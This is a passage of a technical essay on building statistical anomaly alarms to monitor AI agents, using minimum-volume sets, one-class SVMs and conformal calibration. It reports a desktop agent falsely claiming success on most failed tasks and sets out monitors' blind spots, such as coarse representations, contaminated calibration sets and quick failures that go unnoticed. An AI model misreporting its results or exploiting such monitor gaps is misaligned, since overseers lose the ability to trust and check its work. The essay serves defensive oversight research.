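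Using the distance to the k-th nearest logged request fixes this, provided k grows with the log but more slowly. Each disc then contains many requests, so chance matters less and the alarm depends on how dense the log is at that point.

### Plug-in estimates

The plug-in approach estimates the density at each point and keeps the points where the estimate is high. It is called "plug-in" because the estimated density takes the place of the true one. The usual density estimate puts a small bump, or kernel, on each logged point and averages the bumps. *A Plug-in Approach to Support Estimation* (Cuevas and Fraiman, 1997) studies the region where an estimate fₙ exceeds a threshold tₙ that shrinks to zero. The threshold matters because without it, Gaussian bumps, which are positive everywhere, would make the region the entire space, and bumps of limited width would just give a union of balls again.

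The main condition for convergence is that the total error of the density estimate, ∫|fₙ − f|, must shrink faster than the threshold tₙ. Wherever the estimate exceeds tₙ but the true density is zero, the error is at least tₙ per unit of volume, so the volume wrongly included is at most ∫|fₙ − f| divided by tₙ. The result also requires excluding some pathological densities that are zero on a sizeable part of their own support.

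Cuevas and Fraiman point out that convergence is slow when the density fades out gradually, because wide areas of low probability are underrepresented in the sample. An agent's legitimate but rarely used procedures fall in these areas.

For an alarm, the threshold should stay at a fixed density level instead of shrinking. For this case, Vert and Vert (2006) show in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms* that if the density is bounded and has compact support, the excess mass lost by using the estimated level set is at most a constant times the L² distance between the estimated and true densities (the square root of the integrated squared difference). Any density estimate that converges in L² distance therefore gives a consistent region.

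A general objection to the plug-in approach is that it solves a harder problem than necessary. The overseer needs to know where the density crosses one level, not its value everywhere. Scott and Nowak note that proofs for plug-in methods typically assume that the density is smooth everywhere, while proofs for methods that look for the region directly need assumptions about it only near the boundary. *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025), which looks for small prediction sets with guaranteed coverage, follows Scott and Nowak in restricting the class of sets. One reason it gives is that modern learning methods rarely estimate densities.

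### The one-class support vector machine

Schölkopf and colleagues proposed what is probably the best-known method that looks for the region directly. It maps each point x to a vector Φ(x) in a space with very many dimensions, and then looks for a plane that separates most of the logged data from the origin, as far from the origin as possible. In the form used by Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, the problem is to choose a vector w, an offset b and shortfalls ξᵢ so as to

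minimize ½‖w‖² − νb + (1/n) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ b − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The score of a point x is ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩, and the alarm goes off when the score is below b. A logged point may score below b, but it incurs a penalty for its shortfall ξᵢ.

The program needs only inner products, which a kernel function supplies without computing Φ. The common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which is near 1 for similar points and near 0 for dissimilar ones. With this kernel, the score is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps of width σ around logged points. This resembles a kernel density estimate, except that many of the weights may be zero. The points with positive weights are the support vectors.

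The parameter ν controls how many logged points fall outside the region. Raising b slightly lowers the term −νb in proportion to ν and increases the shortfalls in proportion to the share of points that score below b. At the minimum, neither raising nor lowering b can reduce the objective, so the share of points scoring strictly below b is at most ν, and the share scoring b or less is at least ν. With ν = 0.01 and 5,000 logged requests, at most 50 fall outside the region.

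This does not address volume. Davenport and colleagues point out that many settings produce regions with the required mass, and the overseer still has to find the one with the smallest volume. A very small σ gives a separate region around almost every logged point, and a very large σ gives a single smooth region. Davenport and colleagues estimated the volume by drawing artificial points from μ and counting how many fell inside. On five benchmark datasets with between 2 and 20 dimensions, they compared the one-class machine with an ordinary two-class machine trained to tell the data from artificial uniform points. The two-class machine was generally more reliable, and they suspected this was partly because its errors are easier to estimate.

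Until 2006, it was an open question whether the one-class machine's region converged to a minimum-volume set at all. The usual consistency proofs for support vector machines let the penalty on ‖w‖² fade away as data accumulate, but here ν fixes that penalty. Vert and Vert showed that the kernel width can do the job instead. They keep the penalty fixed and let σ shrink to zero, more slowly than about n^(−1/d). Their proof uses n^(−1/(4d)), so that in two dimensions each tenfold increase in the logs narrows the bumps by a quarter. Rescaled so that the alarm boundary is at 1, the score then converges to

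min( f(x)/c, 1 )

where f is the true density and c is a ceiling that the penalty determines. Below the ceiling, the machine is a density estimator. Cutting the score at a value below 1 therefore gives a consistent estimate of the corresponding density level set.

The result does not cover a kernel width that stays fixed as the logs grow. It also does not cover the machine's own boundary, which corresponds exactly to the density level c. The limiting score equals 1 wherever the density exceeds c, so tiny errors could put points deep inside the normal region on the wrong side of that boundary. An overseer who wants the guarantee should set the threshold somewhat lower, for example at the score that 99% of held-back requests exceed, provided that score is below 1.

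### How much an overseer learns from consistency

Requiring consistency rules out methods like the manager's discs, whose error never goes away however many requests are logged. But a consistent method can still do badly with a finite number of logs, because consistency only concerns the limit. For example, if a sequence of radii makes the union of balls consistent, so does the same sequence multiplied by 1,000. With 5,000 logged requests, the original radii might give a sensible region, while the larger radii might give one that contains every request anybody could make. The number of logs needed depends on the shape of the region and the number of dimensions, and can't be read off a consistency theorem.

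An overseer can estimate a region's mass and volume, but not how far that volume is from the volume of the true set, μ*_α, which is unknown. If 10 of 1,000 fresh requests fall outside the region, it holds about 99% of the probability, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The overseer can calculate the region's volume or estimate it by drawing points from μ. If two regions have the same mass, the smaller one is better, but comparing them doesn't show how far it is from the best possible. In the example with three zones, a manager who measured the discs would find a mass of 99% and an area of 2.25, but couldn't tell from those numbers that a better region, with an area of 2, exists.

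The most direct measure of error would be the volume of the symmetric difference, the set of points that are in one of the two sets but not the other. These are the points where the estimated alarm and the ideal alarm disagree. Scott and Nowak, citing Steinwart and colleagues, report that there is no known way to estimate this volume from samples of P alone. They prove that this volume tends to zero whenever E does, if μ is a probability measure and the density has no plateau at the critical level. If there is a plateau, there may be many minimum-volume sets, and a consistent method need not converge to any one of them.

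### What counts as one observation

Scott and Nowak assume that the observations are independent draws from P, but each step of a trajectory depends on the steps before it. An agent that has just looked up an order is likely to check the shop's rules next, and one that has misread a customer's message will probably act on the misreading for the rest of the task.

Dependence doesn't necessarily prevent convergence. *Uniform Approximation and Bracketing Properties of VC classes* proves that classes with a finite VC dimension obey uniform laws of averages even under strong dependence. But dependence reduces the information in a log of a given length. Suppose a log contains 100 trajectories of 50 steps each, and consider the share of steps that fall in some fixed region. If r is the correlation between two steps of the same trajectory in whether they fall in the region, the variance of that share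 is 1 + 49r times what it would be for independent steps. With r = 0.2 the factor is 10.8, so the 5,000 steps estimate the share about as precisely as 460 independent steps would. With r = 1 they are equivalent to 100 independent steps. An overseer who calculated φ with n = 5,000 would be far too confident.

Di and Kolaczyk (2010), in *Complexity-penalized estimation of minimum volume sets for dependent data*, extended Scott and Nowak's approach to data collected over time. Their theory concerns strongly mixing processes, in which events become nearly independent as the time between them grows. For a large class of such processes, they found that choosing the right penalty requires finding only one number, which represents the strength of the dependence. This number isn't known in advance, so they estimate it from the data by subsampling. They used the method to detect abnormal levels of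 Internet traffic, which presents the same difficulty as an agent's log because busy minutes tend to follow one another.

Unlike Internet traffic, agents often start afresh with each task. In *Generalization bounds for minimum volume set estimation based on Markovian data*, Bertail, Ciołek and Clémençon (2018) studied regenerative Markov chains. A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on the current one, and a regenerative chain starts over at certain moments, so the stretches between those moments, called cycles, are independent of each other. Their error bounds depend on the complexity of the class of regions, as before, and also on how often very long cycles occur.

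If the refund agent begins each request with an empty context, the process regenerates at the start of each request, and each trajectory is one cycle, which counts as one observation regardless of its length. The manager's 5,000 points, one per request, count as 5,000 observations if the customers act independently, but as fewer if 300 of the requests came from one defective batch of kettles. An overseer who judges single steps can still use every step to estimate the region, but should count trajectories when assessing its accuracy.

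A step can be common overall but very unusual at a given point in the task, such as a payment made before the checks that normally precede it. Polonik and Yao (2000), in *Conditional minimum volume predictive regions for stochastic processes*, defined a minimum-volume region that changes with the current state of the process, and proved that estimates of its coverage and volume are consistent under strong mixing. However, only logged steps from similar states are informative about the current one, so each region is estimated from a smaller part of the log.

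Trajectories can't be counted as independent observations when an agent carries a memory from one task to the next. If the refund agent writes itself a note such as "this supplier's photographs are always genuine", the note can affect how it handles every later request until somebody deletes it. Its decisions on those requests then share a common cause. If ten copies of the agent each keep their own memory for a year, a cautious overseer would count ten observations, even if the copies have paid thousands of refunds.

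## How many trajectories the estimate needs

If a typical task takes 50 steps, the company with 200 agents, each taking 500 actions a day, completes about 2,000 trajectories a day. How long it must log them before the estimated region is accurate enough to use depends mainly on how much the overseer already knows about the region's shape and on the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers describe each trajectory. The required log grows modestly with the number of dimensions if a simple shape fits, but exponentially if the shape could be almost anything.

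### A fixed family of shapes

Suppose the overseer describes each trajectory by ten numbers and looks for the smallest ball that holds 99% of normal behavior. Balls in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, so V = 11. With δ = 0.05, the overseer needs about 65 million trajectories to reduce the tolerance φ from the previous section to 0.01, and the company would take 89 years to collect them. Even then, the ball is guaranteed to hold only α − 2φ = 97% of normal behavior, so the false-alarm rate could be 3% instead of 1%.

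This bound is very conservative because it has large constants and must hold for every possible distribution. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) gives an error in a ball's mass on the order of √(d/n). If the unstated constant were 1, then 100,000 trajectories, or 50 days of logging, would reduce the error to 0.01. The logging time needed is probably closer to 50 days than to 89 years, because theory far overestimated the errors in Scott and Nowak's experiments.

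In both calculations, the number of trajectories required grows slowly with the dimension. Many overseers would represent a trajectory by a text embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. For balls in 384 dimensions, a common size for small embedding models, the conservative bound requires 2.7 billion trajectories and the optimistic one 3.8 million, each roughly 40 times the figure for ten dimensions.

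However, these figures only measure how close the estimate comes to the best ball. The best ball may itself describe normal behavior very badly, and more logging doesn't fix that. Suppose the ten numbers are independent and Gaussian, nine with a standard deviation of 1 and the tenth with a standard deviation of 10. The true 99% region is a long ellipsoid. A ball wide enough for the long direction is far too wide in the other nine. The smallest ball that holds 99% has a radius of about 26 and roughly two million times the volume of the ellipsoid. If anomalies are evenly spread over a much larger space, roughly two million times as many go unnoticed with the ball as with the ellipsoid.

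Rescaling the tenth number would fix this example, but not one where the long direction is a mixture of several numbers, as when calls and dollars rise together. The overseer can allow all ellipsoids instead, but this requires more trajectories. *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery*, a second paper by the same team (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025), states that ellipsoids in d dimensions have VC dimension d(d + 1)/2 + d, because an ellipsoid needs a length and direction for every axis. That is 65 in ten dimensions and 74,304 in 384. The conservative bound for ten dimensions rises from 65 million trajectories to about 414 million, and the data required grow with the square of the dimension.

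If the overseer happens to choose the right family, the error can shrink at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, d. *Cube root weak convergence of empirical estimators of a density level set* (Berthet and Einmahl, 2020) covers the case where the true region is convex and belongs to the class of candidates, such as all ellipsoids. Under some regularity conditions, the volume on which the estimated and true regions disagree shrinks like n^(−1/3). Halving it therefore takes eight times as much data whether d is 2 or 200, although the starting error can still depend on d. But the overseer has to know that the region is convex and what family it comes from. An agent that does two different jobs probably has a region in two pieces, which is not convex.

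### When the shape is unknown

An overseer that can't assume f belongs to a known family of distributions has to assume something weaker. Rigollet and Vert assume only that the density f is reasonably smooth where it is near the threshold λ, and that it is near λ only in a small region. They describe each property with a number.

The smoothness β measures how well polynomials approximate the density over short distances. The density at x may differ from its Taylor polynomial around a nearby point x₀ by at most a constant times ‖x − x₀‖^β. With β = 1, the density can change by at most a constant times the distance. Larger values of β also restrict how quickly its slope can change.

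The margin exponent γ describes how much of the space has a density f close to the threshold λ. For small ε, the volume of the set where 0 < |f(x) − λ| < ε must be at most a constant times ε^γ. In the standard case, γ = 1, the density crosses the threshold with a nonzero slope. When γ is small, the density is nearly flat near the threshold, so a slight error in estimating it moves the estimated boundary a long way.

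Their method is the plug-in approach with a kernel density estimate. The bumps have some width h, and the estimate at a point is in effect an average over a neighborhood of that width. The averaging blurs the density, which causes an error of about h^β. The neighborhood contains about nh^d logged points, so chance adds an error of about 1/√(nh^d). A wide neighborhood blurs too much, and a narrow one contains too few points. The two errors balance when h is about n^(−1/(2β+d)), which leaves an error in the density of about

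r = n^(−β/(2β+d)).

The estimated region is wrong only where the true density is within about r of the threshold. By the definition of γ, such points have a volume of at most about r^γ. Each of them costs at most r in excess mass (probability minus λ times volume), which gives a total loss of about r^(1+γ). With the logarithms that a careful proof requires, the expected errors are therefore at most constant multiples of

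- n^(−(1+γ)β/(2β+d)) for the loss of excess mass, and
- (n/log n)^(−γβ/(2β+d)) for the volume of the symmetric difference, the set of points where the estimated and ideal alarms disagree.

Rigollet and Vert also prove matching lower bounds when γβ ≤ 1, so no method can beat these rates on every density of this kind. Their proof adds small bumps and dents to a density that is otherwise flat at the threshold. A bump of width h has a height of about h^β and changes the expected number of logged points under it by about nh^(d+β). Chance alone changes that number by about √(nh^d). If h is below n^(−1/(2β+d)), the overseer can't tell the bumps from the dents, or which patches belong in the region.

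Far from the threshold λ, the method only has to determine correctly whether the density is above or below λ, and Rigollet and Vert allow the density there to be almost arbitrarily rough without any change in the rates. For the refund agent, it doesn't matter whether the density at a $45 refund after six calls is 50 or 60 times the threshold. If an agent has a few heavily used routines, the sharp peaks they produce in the density do no harm as long as they are well above the threshold. This also partly answers the complaint that plug-in methods solve a harder problem than necessary.

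### The effect of dimension

The dimension d appears in the denominator of both exponents. If β = γ = 1 and we ignore logarithms, the symmetric difference shrinks like n^(−1/(d+2)), so halving it takes 2^(d+2) times as much data. The loss of excess mass shrinks faster, like n^(−2/(d+2)), because mistakes very close to the threshold add little to it.

| Dimension d | Data needed to halve the symmetric difference | Data needed to halve the loss of excess mass |
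|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 times | 4 times |
| 5 | 128 times | 11 times |
| 10 | 4,096 times | 64 times |
| 20 | 4.2 million times | 2,048 times |
| 40 | 4.4 trillion times | 2.1 million times |
| 384 | 10¹¹⁶ times | 10⁵⁸ times |

With two numbers per request, the refund manager can halve the symmetric difference by increasing the logged requests from 5,000 to 80,000. With 20 numbers per request, halving it would take 21 billion requests. With a 384-dimensional embedding, it would take more requests than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

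High-dimensional space has too many regions to check. If each of 20 numbers is simply "low" or "high", there are about a million combinations, and 5,000 logged requests leave nearly all of them empty. The overseer can't tell which empty combinations are rare and which are merely unobserved.

The size of the initial error depends on constants that the theory doesn't specify, so it can't be worked out from these multipliers. A region estimated from 5,000 points in 20 dimensions might already be good enough, but if it isn't, collecting more logs is not a practical way to improve it. The rates also apply to the hardest densities in the class, and an actual agent's density may be easier to estimate.

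The estimate could need less data if the density of normal behavior is very smooth. Ohn (2026), in *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets*, proves that with γ = 1, the best possible rate for the excess-mass error is about n^(−2β/(2β+d)), including for large β. With d = 20 and β = 20, this is n^(−2/3), so halving the error takes only 2.8 times as much data. Agents' behavior seems unlikely to be that smooth, because it includes whole numbers of calls and exactly repeated routines. An overseer with 5,000 points in 20 dimensions also has no realistic way to check how smooth the density is.

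Ohn's main result concerns a region that varies with some known circumstances. For the refund agent, the circumstance might be the value of the order, with 20 other numbers describing what the agent did. The amount by which an estimated region exceeds the smallest possible one splits exactly into one part from holding the wrong share of the probability and another from having the wrong shape. The best rate for the error in the share depends only on the number of circumstances, while the best rate for the shape error depends on all the dimensions together. In the refund example, with β = 1, halving the error in the share takes 8 times as much data, and halving the shape error takes about 2,900 times as much. The share can be right even when the density estimate is very poor, so an alarm can have a well-controlled false-alarm rate while its boundary is in the wrong place.

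Ohn also shows that a density estimate has to be accurate everywhere near the threshold, not just on average. If its largest error is r, the extra volume due to the wrong shape is of order r², up to a logarithmic factor in some cases. If r is only the root-mean-square error, the guarantee weakens to r^(4/3). For r = 0.01, r² is 0.0001 and r^(4/3) is about 0.002. This is a concern for neural network density models because training usually minimizes an average error.

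Patschkowski and Rohde (2016), in *Adaptation to lowest density regions with application to support recovery*, found that the best rate for the support's symmetric difference is n^(−γβ/(β+d)), up to logarithms, with β in the denominator instead of the 2β for a level set. The support is easier to estimate because chance errors are smaller where the density is close to zero, and a single logged point shows that its location is in the support. An ordinary kernel estimate doesn't achieve this rate, so they designed one that narrows its bumps where data are sparse. With β = γ = 1, halving the error takes 2^(d+1) times as much data, half the multiplier for a level set but still 2.1 million in 20 dimensions. The faster rate is of little use to the overseer of an agent built on a language model, because nearly every output is in that agent's support.

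### When only a few features matter

People usually reply to such numbers that real data are simpler than their dimension suggests. Scott and Nowak make this precise for data in which some of the recorded features are irrelevant. They assume that the density is bounded and that the region's boundary is not too crinkled, meaning that if we cut the space into mᵈ equal cells, the boundary passes through at most a constant times m^(d−1) of them. The best rate for the sum of missing mass and excess volume is then n^(−1/d), which improves to n^(−1/d′) if only d′ ≥ 2 of the features are relevant.

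Their method comes within a logarithmic factor of this rate and doesn't require specifying which features are relevant or how many there are. It builds a decision tree that repeatedly cuts a box in half along one feature, then labels each final box as inside or outside the region. As with the choice of grid for histograms, it makes a cut only if the reduction in volume outweighs the increase in the tolerance. When three of 20 features are relevant, halving the error takes 8 times as much data instead of a million times as much.

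However, a feature is irrelevant in this sense only if the density stays constant as the feature varies over its whole range, which means that the feature is evenly distributed and unrelated to all the others. The time of day might qualify if the agent's requests arrive evenly around the clock. The number of tool calls does not, and neither does a feature that almost never changes. The density depends strongly on such a feature, even though it seems uninformative, and a sudden change in it is the kind of event that should set off an alarm.

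Many of the numbers in a text embedding can be predicted from the rest, though none is pure noise. Scott and Nowak's result doesn't help with this kind of redundancy, so the overseer needs a different result.

### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Suppose the manager records 20 numbers about each refund, but the value of the order and the extent of the damage determine all of them. Each refund is then a point on a curved two-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the 20-dimensional space. The intrinsic dimension of the data is 2 and the ambient dimension is 20.

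Jiang (2017) showed in *Density Level Set Estimation on Manifolds with DBSCAN* that DBSCAN, a well-known clustering method, can exploit such a surface even when its location is unknown. DBSCAN keeps the points that have at least k logged points within a distance ε and links those that are close together. This is nearly the manager's disc rule, with the k-th nearest neighbor in place of the first. A ball of small radius ε around a point on a d-dimensional surface contains a patch of the surface with area proportional to εᵈ, however many dimensions the surrounding space has. The number of neighbors within ε therefore reflects the density along the surface.

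Jiang measures error by the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other region. If the density falls away from the threshold in proportion to distance, the error shrinks like n^(−1/(2+d)), up to logarithmic factors, where d is now the intrinsic dimension. The method can estimate d from the data. *Density estimation on an unknown submanifold* (2019) similarly gives a rate for estimating the density itself that doesn't depend on the ambient dimension.

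*Minimax Rate of Distribution Estimation on Unknown Submanifold under Adversarial Losses* (2022) attributes a separate error term to finding the surface. This term is of order n^(−s/d), where s is the smoothness of the surface. With s = 2 and an intrinsic dimension of 40, halving it takes about a million times as much data, far less than the 4.4 trillion times for the region within the surface. An overseer might therefore find it easier to detect behavior that leaves the surface than behavior that is rare along it.

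The surface also changes what "smallest region" means. A surface has no volume, so the smallest region by volume has a size of zero and isn't unique. Jiang instead measures size by area along the surface. An overseer who does the same needs a separate rule for points off the surface, including how far off they can be.

Real data never lie exactly on a surface, which weakens the reply considerably. *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026) studies points on a surface with a little Gaussian noise added in every direction. The rates for its kernel-based estimates depend on the ambient dimension again, and it suggests that avoiding this would probably require a different kind of estimator. The noise has little effect on a kernel estimate with wide bumps, but the bumps must become narrower as the log grows, and eventually they are narrower than the noise.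 A log of realistic size may never reach that point, so the low-dimensional rates may still describe what happens in practice.

### The intrinsic dimension of language-model representations

The intrinsic dimension of the representation determines whether any of this makes the estimate workable. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) measured it for several embedding models on 10,000 English Wikipedia texts, using an estimator called TwoNN that compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. In d dimensions, the chance that the second neighbor is more than t times as far away as the first is about t^(−d). With t = 1.1, this chance is 83% in two dimensions and 2% in 40, so TwoNN can estimate the dimension from the observed ratios.

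Their estimates ranged from about 11 to 81, depending on the model and the instruction given with the text. For E5-small, whose embeddings have 384 numbers, the estimates were 37.6 and 41.6. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar range, about 5 to 38, for the internal states of language models, which have between 768 and 4,096 coordinates.

At an intrinsic dimension of 40, halving the symmetric difference takes 4.4 trillion times as much data. That is far less than 10¹¹⁶ times as much, but still more than the company with 200 agents can collect. At a dimension of 11 the multiplier is about 8,000, and at 5 it is 128. An overseer with a short initial log could collect 128 times as much data.

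An agent with a narrow job may well be at the lower end, since refund requests vary much less than Wikipedia. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) offers some support for this. Language models wrote variations of a single medical text, and the estimated intrinsic dimension of the variations' 768-dimensional embeddings was between 10 and 21 for one model and between 4 and 32 for another. The estimate grew with the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, so an operator could make an agent's normal region easier to learn by lowering the temperature. But an agent's trajectories cover many different requests, so their dimension may be higher than that of variations on one text.

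The overseer can also choose a representation with a lower dimension. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that the same model, gte-Qwen2, had an intrinsic dimension of about 11 when instructed to prepare texts for clustering and about 38 when instructed to capture fine similarities of meaning. When sorting texts into categories, they could keep only 8 of its 3,584 coordinates and lose very little accuracy. When finding relevant documents or judging how similar two sentences were, performance fell steadily as they removed coordinates. Representations that are easy to learn from therefore keep broad categories and lose details. If the sign of trouble is that a refund went to the wrong account, a representation that records only that a refund was paid makes the region easy to estimate, but the alarm will miss the error.

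Measurements of intrinsic dimension may also be wrong. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte, 2026) argues from theory and experiments that the common estimators don't track the true intrinsic dimension of neural representations. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) warns that estimates for the same texts are sensitive to the choice of embedding. Because the dimension is an exponent, an overseer who measures 11 when the truth is 16 will underestimate, by a factor of 32, the data needed to halve the error. A safer test is to estimate the region from half the log and then from all of it, and see how often the two resulting alarms disagree on new trajectories. Frequent disagreement proves that the estimated region is still changing as data is added, but the alarms can also agree when the region is wrong.

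### The cost of computing the region

Even with enough data, the overseer still has to find the smallest region that fits the data, which is hard even for balls. Finding the smallest ball that encloses all the logged points is easy, but leaving out 1% of them makes it hard because the computer must work out which 1%. In d dimensions, the best ball is determined by at most d + 1 points on its surface, so a computer could in principle try every combination. With 5,000 points in two dimensions, there are about 20 billion combinations of three points, which a computer can manage. In ten dimensions, there are about 10³³ combinations of eleven points, which is too many to try.

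There is probably no efficient algorithm that always finds the smallest ball covering a given share of the points. Gao and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, so such an algorithm would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. They also prove that for any constant ε > 0, no efficient algorithm that outputs balls can always come within a factor of 1 + 1/d^ε of the best radius, unless P = NP.

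The overseer can easily get a crude approximation by trying only balls centered on logged points. By the triangle inequality, one of these balls covers enough points with at most twice the smallest possible radius. But doubling the radius in d dimensions multiplies the volume by 2ᵈ, which is about 10¹¹⁶ when d is 384.

Gao and colleagues do much better by letting the algorithm output an ellipsoid, while still comparing its volume with that of the best ball. The ellipsoid's volume is within a factor exp(d^(1/2+o(1))) of the ball's, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as d grows. Ignoring that term and the constants, the factor for d = 384 is about 300 million, which is equivalent to making the ball's radius about 5% too large. How much this matters again depends on where the anomalies are. Nearly all the volume of a 384-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so a 5% margin would hide a great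 many anomalies if they were evenly spread, but it would make no difference to anomalies that are far away.

The 5% figure also assumes generous slack in coverage. The bound compares the algorithm's ball with the smallest ball that covers slightly more than the target, and the extra radius it allows is inversely proportional to that slack. If the target is 99%, the slack can be at most one percentage point. With constants again set to 1, the bound then allows a radius about six times that of the smallest ball, which is worse than the crude method's guarantee. The result is a real advance in theory, but it offers little to an overseer who wants a 1% false-alarm rate in a few hundred dimensions. Gao and colleagues give a better guarantee when the data inside the smallest ball spread about equally in all directions. In that case, they can find a ball whose volume is within a constant factor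 of the smallest.

Ellipsoids fit most data far better than balls, but the best one is even harder to find. In their second paper, Gao and colleagues show that the difficulty depends on the ratio of the best ellipsoid's longest axis to its shortest. If this ratio can be arbitrarily large, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any approximation of the volume unless P = NP. The proof uses data with a large share of its points on a flat surface of lower dimension. The best ellipsoid is then flat and has zero volume, and detecting whether such a surface exists is NP-hard. This is worrying because the low-dimensional structure that was supposed to make the statistics manageable is similar.

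There is an efficient algorithm for ellipsoids with a bounded axis ratio, and it trades size against coverage. In 384 dimensions with a ratio of 10, one setting guarantees axes that are on average about twice as long as those of the best ellipsoid. The share of normal behavior left outside may be ten times the target or more, depending on an unstated constant, so an overseer who aimed for 1% false alarms might get 10% or more. Assuming a widely studied conjecture, some such dependence on the axis ratio is unavoidable.

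These hardness results concern worst-case data, and an agent's logs aren't constructed to be hard for an algorithm. The one-class support vector machine avoids the search by solving a convex problem, in which step-by-step improvement always leads to the best solution. But it doesn't minimize volume, so its region may be much larger than the overseer needs.

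## Controlling false alarms without knowing the region exactly

An overseer can keep the false-alarm rate close to a chosen value even with a very poor estimate of the normal region. This takes about a thousand normal runs, regardless of how many numbers describe each run. But the method doesn't guarantee how many bad runs the alarm will catch, and it works only while the agent keeps behaving as it did when the overseer collected those runs.

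### Split conformal calibration

The method, split conformal calibration, can start from any anomaly score, meaning any rule that gives each run a single number, higher for stranger runs. The score could be the distance to the nearest logged request or a rating from another language model. The overseer then takes four steps:

1. Divide the log of normal runs at random into a training part and a calibration part.
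2. Build the score using only the training part.
3. Compute the score of each of the n calibration runs.
4. For a new run, count the calibration runs that score at least as high, add 1, and divide by n + 1. Raise an alarm if the result is no larger than the target false-alarm rate.

The number in step 4 is a conformal p-value. Suppose there are n = 999 calibration runs and the target false-alarm rate is 1%. The p-value is 0.01 or less when at most nine calibration runs score at least as high as the new one, so the alarm goes off when the new run is among the ten strangest of the thousand. If the new run is normal and all thousand runs are exchangeable (their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order), the new run is equally likely to have any of the thousand ranks, so its chance of being in the top ten is 1%. Ties can only lower that chance.

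This argument holds regardless of the density, the number of dimensions or the quality of the score. The refund manager did almost the same thing by choosing the distance that only ten of 1,000 held-back requests exceeded, which gives a false-alarm rate of 11/1,001, or 1.1%. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) applies the procedure to language-model agents.

The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the overseer might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that an overseer with only one calibration set may want to know the rate for that set. If the scores have a continuous distribution, this rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is the number of top ranks that trigger the alarm. With n = 999 and a 1% target, this is Beta(10, 990), with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of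 √(0.01 × 0.99/1,001), or about 0.3 percentage points. Nine overseers in ten would get a rate between about 0.5% and 1.6%.

An overseer who wants more certainty can restrict the alarm to the top five ranks. The false alarm rate then averages 0.5% and has about a 97% probability of being at most 1%, but the stricter threshold catches fewer bad runs. Bates and colleagues also give a correction that holds for every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration runs and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

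Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 points takes about 9,900 calibration runs, which the company with 200 agents completes in five days. Halving the standard deviation always takes four times as many runs, whereas halving the error of the region could take millions of times as many in 20 dimensions. Calibration is easier because it estimates only one number, a quantile of the scores. Gao and colleagues prove both kinds of guarantee for a single algorithm. The guarantee on its false-alarm rate requires only exchangeable data. The guarantee that its region is nearly as small as the best ball also requires the data to be independent and the number of observations to grow with the square of the dimension.

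### Measuring false alarms and misses

An overseer can measure missing mass from the false alarms on normal runs. But the number of detections lost to excess volume depends on how much bad behavior falls in that volume, which normal runs don't show.

For example, suppose the score is a new random number for each run. It passes calibration with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it detects only 1% of bad runs, the same share the overseer would catch by reviewing 1% of runs at random. *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* gives a similar example for prediction sets. A set that contains every possible value 99% of the time and is empty otherwise has exactly 99% coverage. An overseer should therefore compare any alarm with a random one of the same rate. Some published robot monitors fail this test. In *RESCUE* (2026), acting on a monitor's alarms was more useful than acting on random ones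 in only 5 of 15 comparisons.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) calibrated an alarm for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent attempted 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, failed 71, and claimed success in 64 of those failures. The researchers set the threshold using only successful runs, with a 10% limit on false alarms. The alarm went off in 6.6% of the successful runs and 42.3% of the failed ones.

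Calculating the 42.3% detection rate was possible only because the benchmark scores every run. A company using the same monitor on its own work could check the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate. It also couldn't tell from the calibration whether the monitor was better than a much simpler one. In a test on held-out runs, an alarm that tracked only how much text the agent produced met the same 10% limit and caught 34% of failures, compared with 41% for the full monitor. The full monitor missed all five failures in the media player and document editor, where runs tended to end quickly with nothing visibly wrong.

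Unnoticed bad runs in the calibration set reduce detection further. Suppose 30 of the 999 calibration runs are frauds that score higher than every normal run. A later fraud of the same kind raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten of the 31 frauds, so the alarm catches about a third of such frauds. With a clean calibration set, it would have caught them all. False alarms would also almost disappear, which the overseer could easily take as a good sign.

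### Many checks in one run

The guarantee covers one check per run, but an overseer may want to check every step. With a 1% false alarm rate per step, 200 independent checks would raise at least one false alarm in 87% of normal runs (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The steps of a run usually depend on each other, so the true figure may be lower, but the per-step rate alone isn't enough to calculate it. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that split conformal prediction at each step gives no guarantee for the whole run.

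The solution is to calibrate on whole runs. The overseer records the highest score at any step in each of the 999 calibration runs, then uses the tenth highest of these 999 scores as the threshold for every step of a new run. A new run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so at most 1% of normal runs trigger one, however strongly their steps depend on each other. The alarm still works in real time because it goes off at the first step above the threshold.

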